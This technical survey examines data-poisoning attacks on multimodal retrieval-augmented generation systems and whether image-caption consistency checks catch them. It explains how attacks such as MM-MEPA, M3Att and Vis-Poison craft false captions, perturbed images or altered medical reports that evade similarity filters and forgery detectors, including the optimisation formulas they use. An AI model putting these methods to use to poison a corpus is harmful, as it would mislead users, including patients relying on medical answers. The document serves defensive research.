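The boundary between the kinds isn't always clear. The test in *BalCapRL* (2026) is whether a person could point to the thing itself or to visible evidence that justifies the claim. Puddles justify "the road is wet", but a group of people doesn't normally justify "they are a family". By the same test, gowns and photographers may support "a formal event" but don't establish which event it was.

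Only a contradiction is a reason for suspicion, and a check that forces every claim into yes or no can't reliably distinguish a contradiction from a claim the picture cannot settle. The picture cannot settle the claim about 2023, so that claim's support could be high or low for reasons unrelated to poisoning. One remedy is to leave such claims out. The prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) already excludes interpretive phrases such as "a majestic sight" because the image alone cannot verify them, and a corpus check could treat dates and most names the same way. But those claims would then go unchecked, so an attacker who keeps the dress black could change the year, the designer or the wearer's name without producing a contradiction.

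Content comparison helps least with questions that only the caption can answer, because the image contains nothing to check the caption against. If the question is about something visible, the generator receives the same image as the check and could, in principle, read the answer from it. These limits weaken the argument for content comparison more than any particular model's error rate does. The check still helps with visible facts, because a generator may follow the text when it contradicts the image. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) studies this vulnerability of vision-language models to false text.

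Even a real contradiction between an image and its text isn't proof of an attack. For example, Ovcharenko and Schelter (2025) found a pink toilet seat on Amazon whose colour was listed as white (*Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images*).

### How well models find a wrong detail

Ovcharenko and Schelter also ran the experiment closest to the dress example. They took four datasets of shop products, each a table of attributes with one photograph per row, and put an error into half of the test rows. They might replace a garment's colour with another from the same column. They also changed the product title to match, so that only the image could reveal the error.

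Small vision-language models did badly. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, given the image and the row but no worked examples, found less than 1% of the errors on every dataset. A related LLaVA model, which was given examples, flagged nearly every row. Classifiers trained on clean rows from the same catalogue did much better. Their best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate, with a maximum of 1) was 0.89 on the smaller of two fashion datasets and 0.75 on the larger. An operator would need trusted entries to train such a classifier, and a corpus on many subjects has no fixed set of columns.

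Larger models find more mismatches between text and images. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) tested models on 5,606 sentences about images, most of them containing a mistake made by a captioning or image-generating model. Human annotators had described each mistake and drawn a box around the relevant part of the image. The models had to do the same, and GPT-5 graded their explanations from 0 to 100.

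| Model | Average | Colour errors | Object errors | Sentences with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 66 | 78 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 64 | 70 | 64 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 44 | 44 | 54 | 82 |

GPT-5 was the best of these models at explaining errors and the worst on correct sentences, while InternVL had the opposite pattern. These scores are not detection rates, and GPT-5 graded its own answers along with the others. Still, they suggest that GPT-5 often reported errors that weren't there, and that part of its advantage came from reporting errors more readily. That would mean more false alarms in a corpus of mostly clean entries. Locating errors was harder than explaining them, and GPT-5's box overlapped the human one by at least 30% in only 34.1% of cases.

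An audit in *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) gives a more direct idea of the false positive rate. Gemini 2.5 checked 1,000 image-caption pairs from a dataset about negation, with a red rectangle marking the relevant object in each image. It disagreed with the dataset's label on 78 pairs, and human reviewers found that the dataset was wrong in 23 of these and Gemini in 55. So about 70% of the pairs it flagged were correctly labelled, and it flagged roughly 5.6% of all correctly labelled pairs. At that rate, a check of all of InfoSeek would flag about 27,000 clean entries. Captions about negation may be harder to check than average, but the rectangle made the task easier.

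### Evidence from out-of-context news photographs

Researchers have studied mismatched images and captions most extensively in news, where people often spread false stories by attaching a real photograph to an account of a different event. The standard benchmark, *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021), is built from photographs and captions published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post.

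They kept each caption unchanged and searched for a convincing wrong photograph in four ways: they looked for one that CLIP matched closely to the caption, one whose own caption was similar, one of the same person in a different setting, or one of the same kind of scene at a different event. For example, they paired a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami with a picture of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. The caption and the photograph had to come from stories at least 30 days apart.

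The task would have been easy with random wrong photographs, since CLIP picked the true image over four random ones 97.39% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs until, in half of them, the wrong photograph matched the caption at least as well as the right one by CLIP's score. By design, the CLIP version they used can do no better than chance when choosing between the two. After training on the mixed benchmark, a CLIP classifier was right about 60% of the time. People recruited online and told not to use a search engine averaged 66% on a sample of 200 pairs, accepting 96% of the true pairs but recognising only 35% of the false ones.

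Later accuracies are much higher. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) reached 93.3% by comparing each image-caption pair with images and text found on the web. But they also reached 80.7% using only the image-caption similarity from a larger CLIP model, which the original filtering had not targeted. They concluded that their classifiers relied on surface similarity rather than on whether the caption was true.

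They demonstrated this on VERITE, a set of 1,000 annotated examples that includes 338 miscaptioned images, where the text is closely related to the photograph but misstates a key fact such as the person, date or event. The dress with its false caption belongs in this category. The classifier that scored 93.3% on NewsCLIPpings caught 13.02% of the miscaptioned images while flagging 7.69% of the true pairs, so it was only slightly better than flagging at random. Searching the web did not help, probably because a miscaptioned image still resembles the material the search finds.

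Training on edited captions raises scores again. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) adapted the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to DGM4+, a dataset where some false captions tell a different story and others change descriptive details. The model classified 96.13% of the validation pairs correctly. But it marked no misleading words in 207 of the 446 manipulated pairs, so in many cases it may not have located the contradiction.

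Such high scores may also come from cues in the text alone. In an earlier dataset with altered names, the edits had left traces in the wording, and Luo and colleagues showed that a text-only model was right 90% of the time, against 93% for a system that also used the images. *NepOOC-M* (2026) reports a similar result for a Nepali-English benchmark, where text alone was often enough, largely because of how the benchmark was built. Prasad and Chakravarthi give no result for captions alone, so it is unclear how much of the 96.13% comes from comparing text with image. Generalisation is also in doubt, since HAMMER, a detector that had scored 93.19% on the original DGM4 dataset, scored 19.10% on DGM4+.

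### When the checking model misreads the image

The check assumes that the model describes the image correctly, but the model is sometimes wrong. In one case from *SAGE* (2026), the task was to find a photograph of Stobhill Hospital in Glasgow. For a different photograph, with a sign that clearly reads "Moorgreen Hospital", the model gave a probability of 0.986 that signage identified the building as Stobhill. It gave 0 for the correct photograph. This single example was chosen to illustrate a failure, but it shows that a model can confidently answer yes to a question containing the attacker's claim even when the image refutes it.

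A stricter procedure would catch some of these errors. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) counts a model as recognising something only if it answers yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same type. For the dress, the check could ask separately whether it is white, black, red or blue, and disregard the model's answers if it says yes to more than one. Having the model describe the image before it reads the stored caption also helps, because the caption then can't influence the description.

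Comparing names requires particular care. In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), the vision-language model Pixtral-12B failed to correctly name what was shown in about 24% of the images, sometimes because it confused similar things, such as one ocean liner with another. A check that treated every such failure as a contradiction would flag many unpoisoned entries.

*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that recur in generated captions whenever a particular visual feature is present. If a model misdescribes a certain fabric or type of building, a check based on its captions will repeatedly flag unpoisoned entries that show that feature. An attacker who discovers the pattern could choose photographs for which the model's mistake agrees with the false caption.

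The attacker supplies the image, and so controls part of the checking model's input. An attacker with access to that model could alter the pixels until it outputs "white" for a black dress. If the operator uses the same model to check content and to write answers, one altered image might cause errors in both steps. Using a different model for the check would make this harder, though an altered image can sometimes produce errors in several models.

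### Model calls per entry

These checks cost far more than comparing embeddings. VDC's costs were low partly because a classifier has few labels, so the questions about "koala" served for every image with that label. In a retrieval corpus nearly every caption is different, and each one needs its own questions. The following counts assume six claims or specific questions per caption, and one call for each description, answer or comparison:

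| Check | Calls for a new entry | Calls after someone edits the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Generated caption compared with stored caption | 2 | 1 |
| VDC with two general and six specific questions | 11 | 9 |
| One yes-or-no question per claim | 7 | 7 |
| The same, with three wrong alternatives per claim | 25 | 25 |

At 11 calls per entry, checking all of InfoSeek would take about 5.3 million calls. Run one at a time at a second each, they would take about two months, compared with around two hours for CLIP similarity. Running them in parallel would save time but not money. Ovcharenko and Schelter interviewed the data quality team of a large online shop with tens of millions of products. The shop uses language models to check a few selected attributes, but even this was expensive and hard to extend to others.

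Checking only the five entries retrieved for a query reduces the number to 55 calls. Generated captions take less work to maintain because they depend only on the image. The operator can generate and store one when the entry arrives. If someone later changes "black" to "white" in the entry's own caption, a single text comparison can test the edit.

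## Attacks that make image and caption agree

Every check described so far relies on a conflict between an entry's image and its caption. The main objection to these checks is that an attacker who targets retrieval doesn't need to create such a conflict. The attacker can make both the image and the caption, or pair a real image with a false caption that still fits it.

The retrieval condition even tends to pull the two halves together. Suppose the retriever uses the hybrid score of Edemacu and Shokri, which adds up the query-image and query-caption similarities. The attacker then wants both to be high. With $a$ for the cosine between query and image and $b$ for the cosine between query and caption, the image-caption similarity is

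$$\cos(I,t)=ab+\rho\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine between the image and caption vectors after the component along the query is removed from each. With the invented values $a=0.3$ and $b=0.8$, the first term is 0.24, and so is the entry's similarity if the remaining components are unrelated ($\rho=0$). That is about the average for honest pairs in the experiment with sheep captions and aeroplane photographs. An attacker who fits both the image and the caption to the query may therefore get a normal-looking similarity without trying for one, though this isn't guaranteed because $\rho$ can be negative.

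### Images generated to match the false caption

Ha and colleagues (ACL 2026) describe four attack settings. Two are local, with one planted entry for each targeted question. The other two are global, with one or a few planted entries meant to spoil the answers to all questions.

In the simplest local setting, the attacker has no access to any part of the system and plants a pair like the white dress, a false caption with an image generated to match. The matching image disguises the false caption, and in the system Ha and colleagues tested, it also made the attack more effective. When they kept the true image and changed only its caption, creating a mismatch that a consistency check could catch, almost no answers changed, probably because the generator still received the photograph of the black dress.

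In the second local setting, the attacker also has access to the retriever. The attack starts from the same generated image $I$ and adds a small change $\delta$ to its pixels, chosen to bring the image's embedding closer to that of the query $q$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(I+\delta),\,f_{\text{text}}(q)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, so a person still sees much the same white dress. The change is unlikely to spoil the image's agreement with the caption, because the query and caption both describe the same dress and moving the image towards one will usually move it towards the other.

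The global settings take this further by pushing a single image towards all the queries at once. If $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are query embeddings of length 1 and $x$ is the image's embedding, also of length 1, the average similarity is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x\cdot q_i=x\cdot\bar q\le\|\bar q\|$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the query embeddings. The best possible $x$ points straight at that average. How well it does depends on how tightly the queries cluster, because for a large number of queries $\|\bar q\|^2$ is roughly their average cosine with one another. If that average were 0.5 (an invented figure), the ideal image would have an average cosine of about 0.71 with the queries. Because of the modality gap, an honest image usually gets about 0.3, even with a query it answers. A real picture may not reach the ideal point, but it only has to get closer to the queries than the honest images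 do. In the second global setting the attacker also has access to the reranker and the generator, and optimises the image against all three components.

### An audit that detected nothing

Ha and colleagues checked their own poisoned entries for agreement between image and text. They set the threshold to flag 5% of more than 50,000 benign samples. At that threshold, the detection rate for the poisoned entries was 0% in all four settings.

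The audit flagged none of the poisoned entries. If their scores had been distributed like those of honest entries, about 5% would have fallen below the threshold and been flagged. The poisoned images and captions could match each other better than honest ones do, or the result could be luck in a small sample.

Ha and colleagues give the percentages but not the number of entries they are based on. The global settings plant only one or five entries in total. For the local settings, the number is plausibly 125, one for each question in the MultimodalQA test. The table shows how much a result of zero would mean in each case, assuming the audit flags each entry independently.

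| Poisoned entries tested | Chance of no detections if they score like honest entries | Highest true detection rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 125 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The two global results are weak evidence, because zero detections would be expected with one entry and likely with five, even if the entries were ordinary. If the local results rest on about 125 entries, they are strong evidence that the generated pairs match better than typical honest pairs.

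A simple explanation is that an image model draws what the caption describes, whereas people often write captions about things their photographs don't show. Few generated pairs therefore fall at the badly matched end of the range, where the threshold lies. The improvement in matching doesn't need to be large. If scores follow a bell curve and the poisoned entries average one standard deviation above the honest ones, the audit would flag only 0.4% of the poisoned entries and would most likely find none among 125.

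If an operator also flags pairs that match suspiciously well, the second threshold produces more false positives, and the attacker could still lower the similarity by adding a date or another detail that no picture shows.

The global entries probably passed for a different reason. An image pushed close to all queries has moved towards the text embeddings, so it should have a fairly high cosine similarity with almost any caption. Its score would then be weak evidence that the caption describes the picture. If the two don't match, a new caption generated from the image might reveal this when the embeddings don't. This wouldn't work on the local entries, because the picture does show a white dress.

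### False captions for real images

Edemacu and Shokri argue that pixel changes can degrade an image enough for forensic classifiers to detect them. Their attack, MM-MEPA, changes only the caption. It suits settings such as product listings and news archives, where someone controls the images but many people can edit the text.

The attacker wants a caption that is as similar as possible to the query, but an operator may be checking captions against images. MM-MEPA therefore includes the expected check as a constraint. For an image $I$ and a query $q$, it looks for the caption $t$ that solves

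$$\max_{t}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(q),f_{\text{text}}(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(I),f_{\text{text}}(t)\big)\ge\tau$$

The floor $\tau$ is the lowest image-caption similarity the attacker will accept. The attacker introduces the false answer by considering only captions that contain it. The formula itself does not measure whether a caption is true.

Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. The constraint limits the caption to points whose cosine with the image is at least $\tau$. These points form a spherical cap centered on the image, like the part of the globe within a certain distance of the North Pole. The attacker searches this cap for the caption nearest to the query.

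The modality gap makes this cap very wide. Honest captions are about 70 degrees from their images, so an operator who wants to keep them has to accept captions at that distance. With a floor of 0.25, the cap extends 75.5 degrees from the pole, and two captions inside it can be up to 151 degrees apart, so knowing that a caption is in the cap tells the operator little about what it claims.

An attacker can't choose just any point in the cap, since most points don't correspond to a sentence. Edemacu and Shokri have a language model write several candidate captions, discard those below the floor and keep the remaining one that is most similar to the query. Here is how the choice might go for the real photograph of the black dress, with invented similarities and a floor of 0.25:

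| Candidate caption | Similarity to image | Similarity to query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour dress did Jennie wear at the 2023 Met Gala? The answer is white. | 0.21 | 0.88 | Below the floor |
| Jennie wearing a white dress at the 2023 Met Gala | 0.31 | 0.81 | Chosen |
| A woman in a white gown on a staircase | 0.33 | 0.52 | Allowed, but further from the query |

Because of the floor, the attacker picks a caption that reads like an ordinary one instead of the first caption, which repeats the question. Suppose the honest caption, "Jennie wearing a black dress at the 2023 Met Gala", has a similarity of 0.32 to the image. To flag the false caption and keep the honest one, the operator would need a threshold between 0.31 and 0.32, which would also flag a great many other honest entries in the corpus.

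Edemacu and Shokri also give a softer version, which drops the floor and maximises the query similarity plus $\lambda$ times the image similarity. In the example, the first caption wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.7, the second wins between 0.7 and 14.5, and the third wins above 14.5. So a wide range of weights leads to the same choice as the floor.

### What MM-MEPA achieved

Edemacu and Shokri found the overlap mentioned earlier between the similarity scores of honest and planted captions. It appeared with four retrievers (CLIP, OpenCLIP, FLAVA and SigLIP) on both MultimodalQA and WebQA. They compared honest and planted captions for the same image, so differences between images can't account for the overlap.

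They show the distributions as curves and give no AUROC or detection rate. They also don't compare captions chosen with and without the floor. The floor may contribute very little, since a language model asked for a plausible caption would mostly stay on the image's subject anyway.

It is less clear how much damage the captions did. The headline success rate is 91.6%, on MultimodalQA with BLIP-2 as the generator and SigLIP as the retriever. But SigLIP found the right image for only 15.2% of the questions even before the attack.

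| Retriever | Right image retrieved, no attack | Planted caption retrieved | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 44.8% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 48.0% |
| SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 91.6% |

With so little competition from unpoisoned entries, a caption written for the query can easily rank first. SigLIP matches images and captions better than CLIP in other tests, so the 15.2% probably reflects how this retriever was set up. The attack succeeded about half the time against the two retrievers that worked properly.

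Even that is probably too high, because their word-for-word count includes some answers that the attack didn't cause. The success rates on MultimodalQA are consistent with 202 queries, but the retrieval rates are consistent with 230. If those totals are right, CLIP with BLIP-2 had 101 successes but retrieved the planted caption only 93 times, so at least eight successes happened without it. The fall in accuracy is a safer measure, and it is still serious. On WebQA, where the generator reads two entries, accuracy fell from 39.4% to 6.3% for OpenCLIP with the generator LLaVA, although the retriever still found a correct image for 64.8% of the questions.

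This is hard to reconcile with Ha and colleagues' finding that a false caption on the true image changed almost no answers. Differences in retrieval may explain part of the gap. Their system ranks entries by image alone, so a false caption can't improve an entry's rank, whereas the hybrid score depends directly on the caption. The two studies also used different generators, and some generators give more weight to text than others. Whether an attacker needs a matching image therefore seems to depend on the system.

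Unlike in the generated white dress example, a caption from MM-MEPA can still contradict its picture. In one published example, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. The planted caption describes them as stud earrings, and the other retrieved captions don't mention earrings. A model that examined the right part of the photograph could detect the error. Edemacu and Shokri conclude only that simple cosine checks are ineffective, and they suggest testing captions against individual regions of the image in future work.

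### Matching pairs when the query is a photograph

Liu and colleagues attack a system whose queries include a photograph, so a planted image has to resemble that photograph. They describe two ways to do this. The dirty-label attack pairs the user's own photograph with a false text that may not fit it. The clean-label attack starts from an image that fits the false text and changes its pixels slightly so that its embedding moves closer to that of the user's photograph.

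A person sees the clean-label entry as an image and text that belong together, but the encoder under attack represents the image as similar to the user's photograph. A check that uses the same encoder would in effect compare the user's photograph with the false text. The score may still be normal, because the text has to be about the subject of the photograph to answer the question. A model unaffected by the pixel changes would compare the original image with the text written for it, and would also find a match.

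Liu and colleagues planted five pairs for each query. Across both forms of the attack, the success rate reached 98% on InfoSeek. Five pairs can fill most or all of the results the retriever passes on, which removes the honest entry that protected many answers in the study by Ha and colleagues. Liu and colleagues showed that well-matched pairs can work as an attack, but they did not measure how often a consistency check detects such pairs, because none of the four defences they tested compares an image with its text.

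### Small changes to medical reports

The attacks on single questions require the attacker to know roughly what users will ask. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents M3Att, an attack without this requirement. M3Att targets systems that take a medical image, retrieve similar images with their reports, and pass these to a generator.

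M3Att takes advantage of how alike medical images are. Chest X-rays show the same anatomy from the same few angles, so their embeddings fall into tight clusters, and a new patient's X-ray will probably land in one of them. The attacker divides a sample of images into clusters and averages the embeddings near each centre to get a target $\mu_c$. The attacker then takes a real image $x$ close to that target and changes it within a small bound so that it comes closer still:

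$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x+\delta),\mu_c\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The result is an unusually typical X-ray, which a retriever will fetch for many different patients. One image went from ranking in the top five for 0.01% of queries to ranking there for 5%. Yang and colleagues plant 40 such images, one per cluster, which is less than 1% of each corpus.

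The attached text starts as the image's real report, and a language model then changes some of its conclusions. It may turn a "massive" finding into a "moderate" one, replace the diagnosis with a disease that looks similar on the image, or postpone the recommended follow-up. Yang and colleagues chose subtle changes because generators tend to reject or correct blatant medical errors, but subtle changes are also harder for a consistency check to catch. The severity of a finding is at least partly visible, but an X-ray may not show which of two similar-looking diseases the patient has, and no X-ray shows when a follow-up is due. Many of the false claims are therefore neutral, in the sense used earlier for captions.

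Yang and colleagues tested a consistency filter that discards entries with low image-text cosine similarity before retrieval. They also tested two kinds of score pruning, which remove retrieved entries whose similarity to the query is unusually high or low. The table gives the share of queries with at least one poisoned entry in the top one, three or five results, on a chest X-ray dataset with CLIP as the retriever.

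| Defence | First result | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.56% | 60.69% | 75.87% |
| Consistency filter | 29.87% | 50.78% | 57.89% |
| Removing very high scores | 25.17% | 58.89% | 70.44% |
| Removing low scores | 32.56% | 58.89% | 73.21% |

The paper reports that the consistency filter and two clustering defences left the attack's retrieval success largely unchanged. This seems to understate the filter's effect, since it lowered success in the top five results by 18 percentage points, more than any of the other six defences tested. It lowered success for the first result alone by less than three points, and removing entries with very high scores worked better there. So the filter's benefit depends on how many entries the generator reads.

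The results also don't include the filter's false positive rate, so it's unclear how much of the reduction comes from telling poisoned entries apart from clean ones. Each cluster has only one planted image. A filter that removed a quarter of the corpus at random would remove about a quarter of those images, and could lower success in the top five by a similar amount.

Another of their tests measured how natural the false reports look. Two doctoral candidates in medicine tried to pick out the altered reports in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score was 0.09 when the pool contained two altered reports and 0.49 when it contained 20. They judged the texts without the X-rays, so the test shows only that the reports read naturally. A radiologist who could see the X-ray might do better, at least on severity.

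M3Att reduced performance on the medical tasks by 8.78% on average when the system retrieved one entry per query. That average includes the many queries for which no poisoned entry ranked first, and the effect was much larger when one did. GPT-5 was tested on yes-or-no questions about the MIMIC chest X-rays, scored so that guessing gets 0% and perfect answers get 100%. It scored 73.16% with a clean corpus, 61.34% with no retrieval, and 50.00% on the questions for which a poisoned entry ranked first. These scores don't cover exactly the same questions, but the comparison suggests that a poisoned report can leave the generator less accurate than it would be with no report.

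### What encoders fail to register

The attacks that leave a real contradiction in the entry, such as MM-MEPA, succeed because the encoder barely registers it. For embeddings of length 1, replacing a true caption $t$ with a false one $t'$ lowers the similarity to the image $x$ by

$$x\cdot t-x\cdot t'=x\cdot(t-t')$$

A similarity check uses only the embeddings of the image and the caption. A false caption scores lower than the true one only if the two captions have different embeddings and the image's embedding is closer to that of the true caption. If the image's embedding doesn't capture the colour of a dress, "black dress" and "white dress" get nearly the same score, even if the encoder distinguishes them in text.

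The reduction also has to stand out from the ordinary variation between honest entries. If honest and poisoned scores both follow bell curves with the standard deviation of about 0.07 mentioned earlier, a check with a 5% false positive rate has these detection rates:

| Reduction in similarity caused by the lie | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.03 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 41% |
| 0.20 | 89% |

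A caption about the wrong subject can lower the similarity between image and caption by 0.10 or more, while one wrong word in an otherwise accurate caption often changes it very little. The exact figures depend on the encoder and the corpus, but small reductions are almost useless for detecting poisoning.

Much of this comes from how these encoders are trained. During training, CLIP has to pick the right caption for an image from a large batch of web captions. For a photograph of Jennie at the gala, the other captions might be about a tractor, a kitchen and a football match. Recognising a woman in a dress is enough to choose correctly, so training does little to make the network encode the dress's colour. Colour would matter only if the batch included a caption about a similar dress in another colour.

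Counts, word order and negation matter even less often in training. To learn counts, the network would need to be trained on captions about two dogs and three dogs together. To learn word order, it would need pairs such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", which use the same words in a different order. Negation is rarer still, since people seldom write captions about what a picture lacks, and the embedding of "a street with no cars" may lie close to that of "a street with cars". Encoders of this kind generally register which objects are present better than they register attributes, counts, negation or word order. Attackers can exploit this weakness without knowing about it, because the natural way to write a plausible lie is to name the right person and event and get one attribute wrong.

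The medical edits have the same form. A report that describes a "moderate" effusion instead of a "massive" one still names the same finding in the same organ. Long reports are also a problem because CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Software usually cuts off the rest, so a false statement late in the report may not affect the score.

Encoders can also give too much weight to words in a picture. Many images on the web contain text that their captions repeat, such as posters, book covers and product packaging, so matching the printed words to the caption is an easy way to do well in training. The standard demonstration is an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod", which CLIP classifies as an iPod. A sign or watermark that repeats the caption's words can therefore raise the similarity measured by a consistency check, even when the rest of the picture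 contradicts the caption.

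## Images altered only in the detail that decides the answer

A false caption on a real photograph creates a contradiction that a good enough model could find. An attacker can avoid this contradiction by altering the photograph instead of the caption. Suppose the stored caption is "Jennie at the 2023 Met Gala" and someone recolours the dress white. The caption still fits the image, but the image now supports the wrong answer to a question about the dress's colour.

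*Vis-Poison* is the main study of this attack. Its attacker adds one image per targeted question, can't write or edit any caption, and has no access to the retriever or the generator. An image generated from scratch may lack the features that identify a rare bird or a particular building, so the attacker starts from a genuine image that answers the question and changes only the part that decides the answer. One question is about the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup pub in Chester. They are red in the original photograph and black in the altered one.

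### What a caption leaves out

The attack works because a caption and a question can be about different parts of the same image. A caption describes what is most noticeable, so a caption for the pub would probably mention the building and the street but not the downspouts. The change affects the generator's answer only when a user asks about the downspouts.

*Vis-Poison* illustrates this with a photograph of a rooster. When the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B captions the photograph, its attention (the weight it gives each part of the input) falls mainly on the overall content, but it shifts to the feet when the model is asked how many toes a rooster has. An attacker who added a toe could therefore hope that the caption would still describe an ordinary rooster while the generator counted the extra toe. This is only one picture, and attention maps are weak evidence of why a model gives an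 answer, so the main evidence for the attack is the experiments.

### How often the attack worked

The questions come from WebQA. Of 6,046 suitable questions, 4,416 yielded an altered image that a checking model accepted as evidence for the wrong answer. The main tests use 1,260 of these, 140 for each of nine edit types. Half are "easy" questions, which two models both answered correctly without an image, and half are "hard" questions, which both got wrong.

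Each altered image was added to a corpus of up to 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. In caption-based retrieval, a model writes a caption for every image and the retriever compares the query with these captions. In shared-embedding retrieval, an encoder such as CLIP compares the query directly with the images. Either way, the generator receives only the top-ranked image and none of the text.

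The attack succeeds if the altered image ranks first and the generator gives the attacker's answer. The table shows each result as a share of the 1,260 questions, tested with a corpus of 30,000 entries. The ranges cover results across nine captioning models or three encoders. For overall success, they also cover six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Retrieval and outcome | COCO | Flickr30k |
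|---|---|---|
| Caption-based, altered image ranked first | 57.2–79.8% | 67.0–88.0% |
| Shared-embedding, altered image ranked first | 66.75–84.05% | 70.87–87.70% |
| Caption-based, attack succeeded | 40.16–58.89% | 47.06–65.40% |
| Shared-embedding, attack succeeded | 45.63–61.19% | 48.10–63.89% |

Most of the variation comes from retrieval. Given the altered image directly, the six generators gave the attacker's answer at similar rates, from 68.1% to 73.1%. The average rate was still 62.4% on questions that a generator had answered correctly without an image. Telling generators to rely less on images would lose some of the benefit of genuine images, which raised their average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%.

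The success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice, for two reasons. COCO and Flickr30k contain few pictures of the particular birds, buildings and paintings in the questions, and *Vis-Poison* does not mention adding the genuine photographs that the attacker edited. A real corpus might already contain the unaltered picture of the pub, which is so similar to the altered one that either could rank first. The rates also exclude edits that the checking model rejected. In a separate test of 180 attempts, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 73.9% of the 134 accepted images but only 60.0% of all 180.

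Some details were much easier to falsify than others. These are the average rates at which the generators gave the attacker's answer when they received the altered image directly, so they do not include retrieval failures:

| What the edit changed | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86.9% |
| An object or part, replaced with another | 83.0% |
| Signs, labels or printed numbers | 78.6% |
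| Texture, material or pattern | 76.3% |
| A person's pose or appearance | 74.0% |
| Shape or proportion | 59.2% |
| Setting or background | 58.7% |
| Number of objects or parts | 58.0% |
| Position or arrangement | 53.9% |

Colour is also an attribute that encoders register poorly, so the most effective edits may be among the hardest to detect with embedding similarity. Edits that changed a count, such as adding a toe to the rooster, were less reliable.

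### How close the altered images stay to the originals

*Vis-Poison* measured how far the edits moved the embeddings of 180 images, using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The distance was below 0.2 for 98.9% of the pairs of original and altered images, and for 88.3% of the pairs of captions generated from them. These small distances help explain why the altered images still ranked well.

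A distance of 0.2 between the original and altered images does not show whether an image-caption check would detect the edit, because 0.2 is large on the scale such a check uses. Suppose the original image has a cosine of 0.8 with the altered one and 0.3 with the caption. The altered image's similarity to the caption could then lie anywhere between −0.33 and 0.81. This range comes from the earlier formula for an image and a caption fitted to the same query, with the original image in place of the query. The real change is probably tiny when the caption doesn't mention the altered detail, and a similarity check would then do little better than random flagging. But *Vis-Poison* reports no image-caption similarities, so this is an estimate.

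### Forgery detection and fact-checking

Two safeguards were tested on 180 altered images. TruFor, a forgery detector that looks for inconsistencies in an image's pixels and noise, blocked seven (3.89%). Its average score was 0.1087, far below its default threshold of 0.5. The other safeguard examined captions that GPT-5.4 had generated from the images. It screened them for attempts to manipulate a model, then used another model to check their claims on the web. It blocked 41 captions (22.78%).

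TruFor examines only the image and the text safeguard examines only the caption, so neither checks whether the two are consistent. The text safeguard can work when the attack is in the text. It blocked every sample from PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that plants instructions for the generator. A caption of an altered image contains no such instructions and often omits the false detail, which leaves the fact-checker nothing to refute. The fact-checker also accepted any claim unless it found clear evidence against it.

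*Vis-Poison* does not report a false positive rate for either safeguard. If the text safeguard also blocked a fifth of the captions generated from genuine images, its 22.78% block rate would be little better than chance.

Research on AI edits makes the low figure for TruFor less surprising. An editor can paste a generated region into the original, which leaves the surrounding pixels untouched, or regenerate the whole picture while keeping most of it looking the same. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) reported that regeneration destroys the traces that tools for locating forgeries depend on. Detectors of AI-generated images can still recognise such a picture as synthetic, but they can't show which part has changed in meaning. They can also flag a genuine photograph that someone has only enhanced with AI, which would add false positives in a corpus open to the public. Both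 kinds of tool did worse in *TGIF2* on edits by FLUX.1, a newer group of image models.

A vision-language model trained to find edits may do better. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for recognising genuine images and for drawing a box around the altered area in edited ones. It detected edits more accurately than four other methods on all four test datasets. However, its training data included the same four collections, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect edits from an unfamiliar tool. Such a detector needs no caption, which is an advantage here, but an edited image isn't necessarily poisoned. For example, a shop may retouch a product photograph without changing anything a customer would ask about.

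### Comparing an altered image with its own caption

In the caption-based system, the only text attached to an altered image $I'$ is a caption $g(I')$ that the captioning model $g$ generated from that image. Comparing the two is close to circular because both depend only on $I'$. Disagreement suggests that the model made a mistake, while agreement suggests that it described the altered image correctly, which is no evidence that the image is genuine.

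The pub shows what a check would need in order to find the alteration:

| Stored caption | Where it came from | Compared with the altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A brick pub on a street corner | Generated from the altered photograph | Agreement |
| A brick pub with black downspouts | Generated from the altered photograph | Agreement on the false detail |
| The Bull & Stirrup, Chester | Written by someone who knew the real pub | Agreement |
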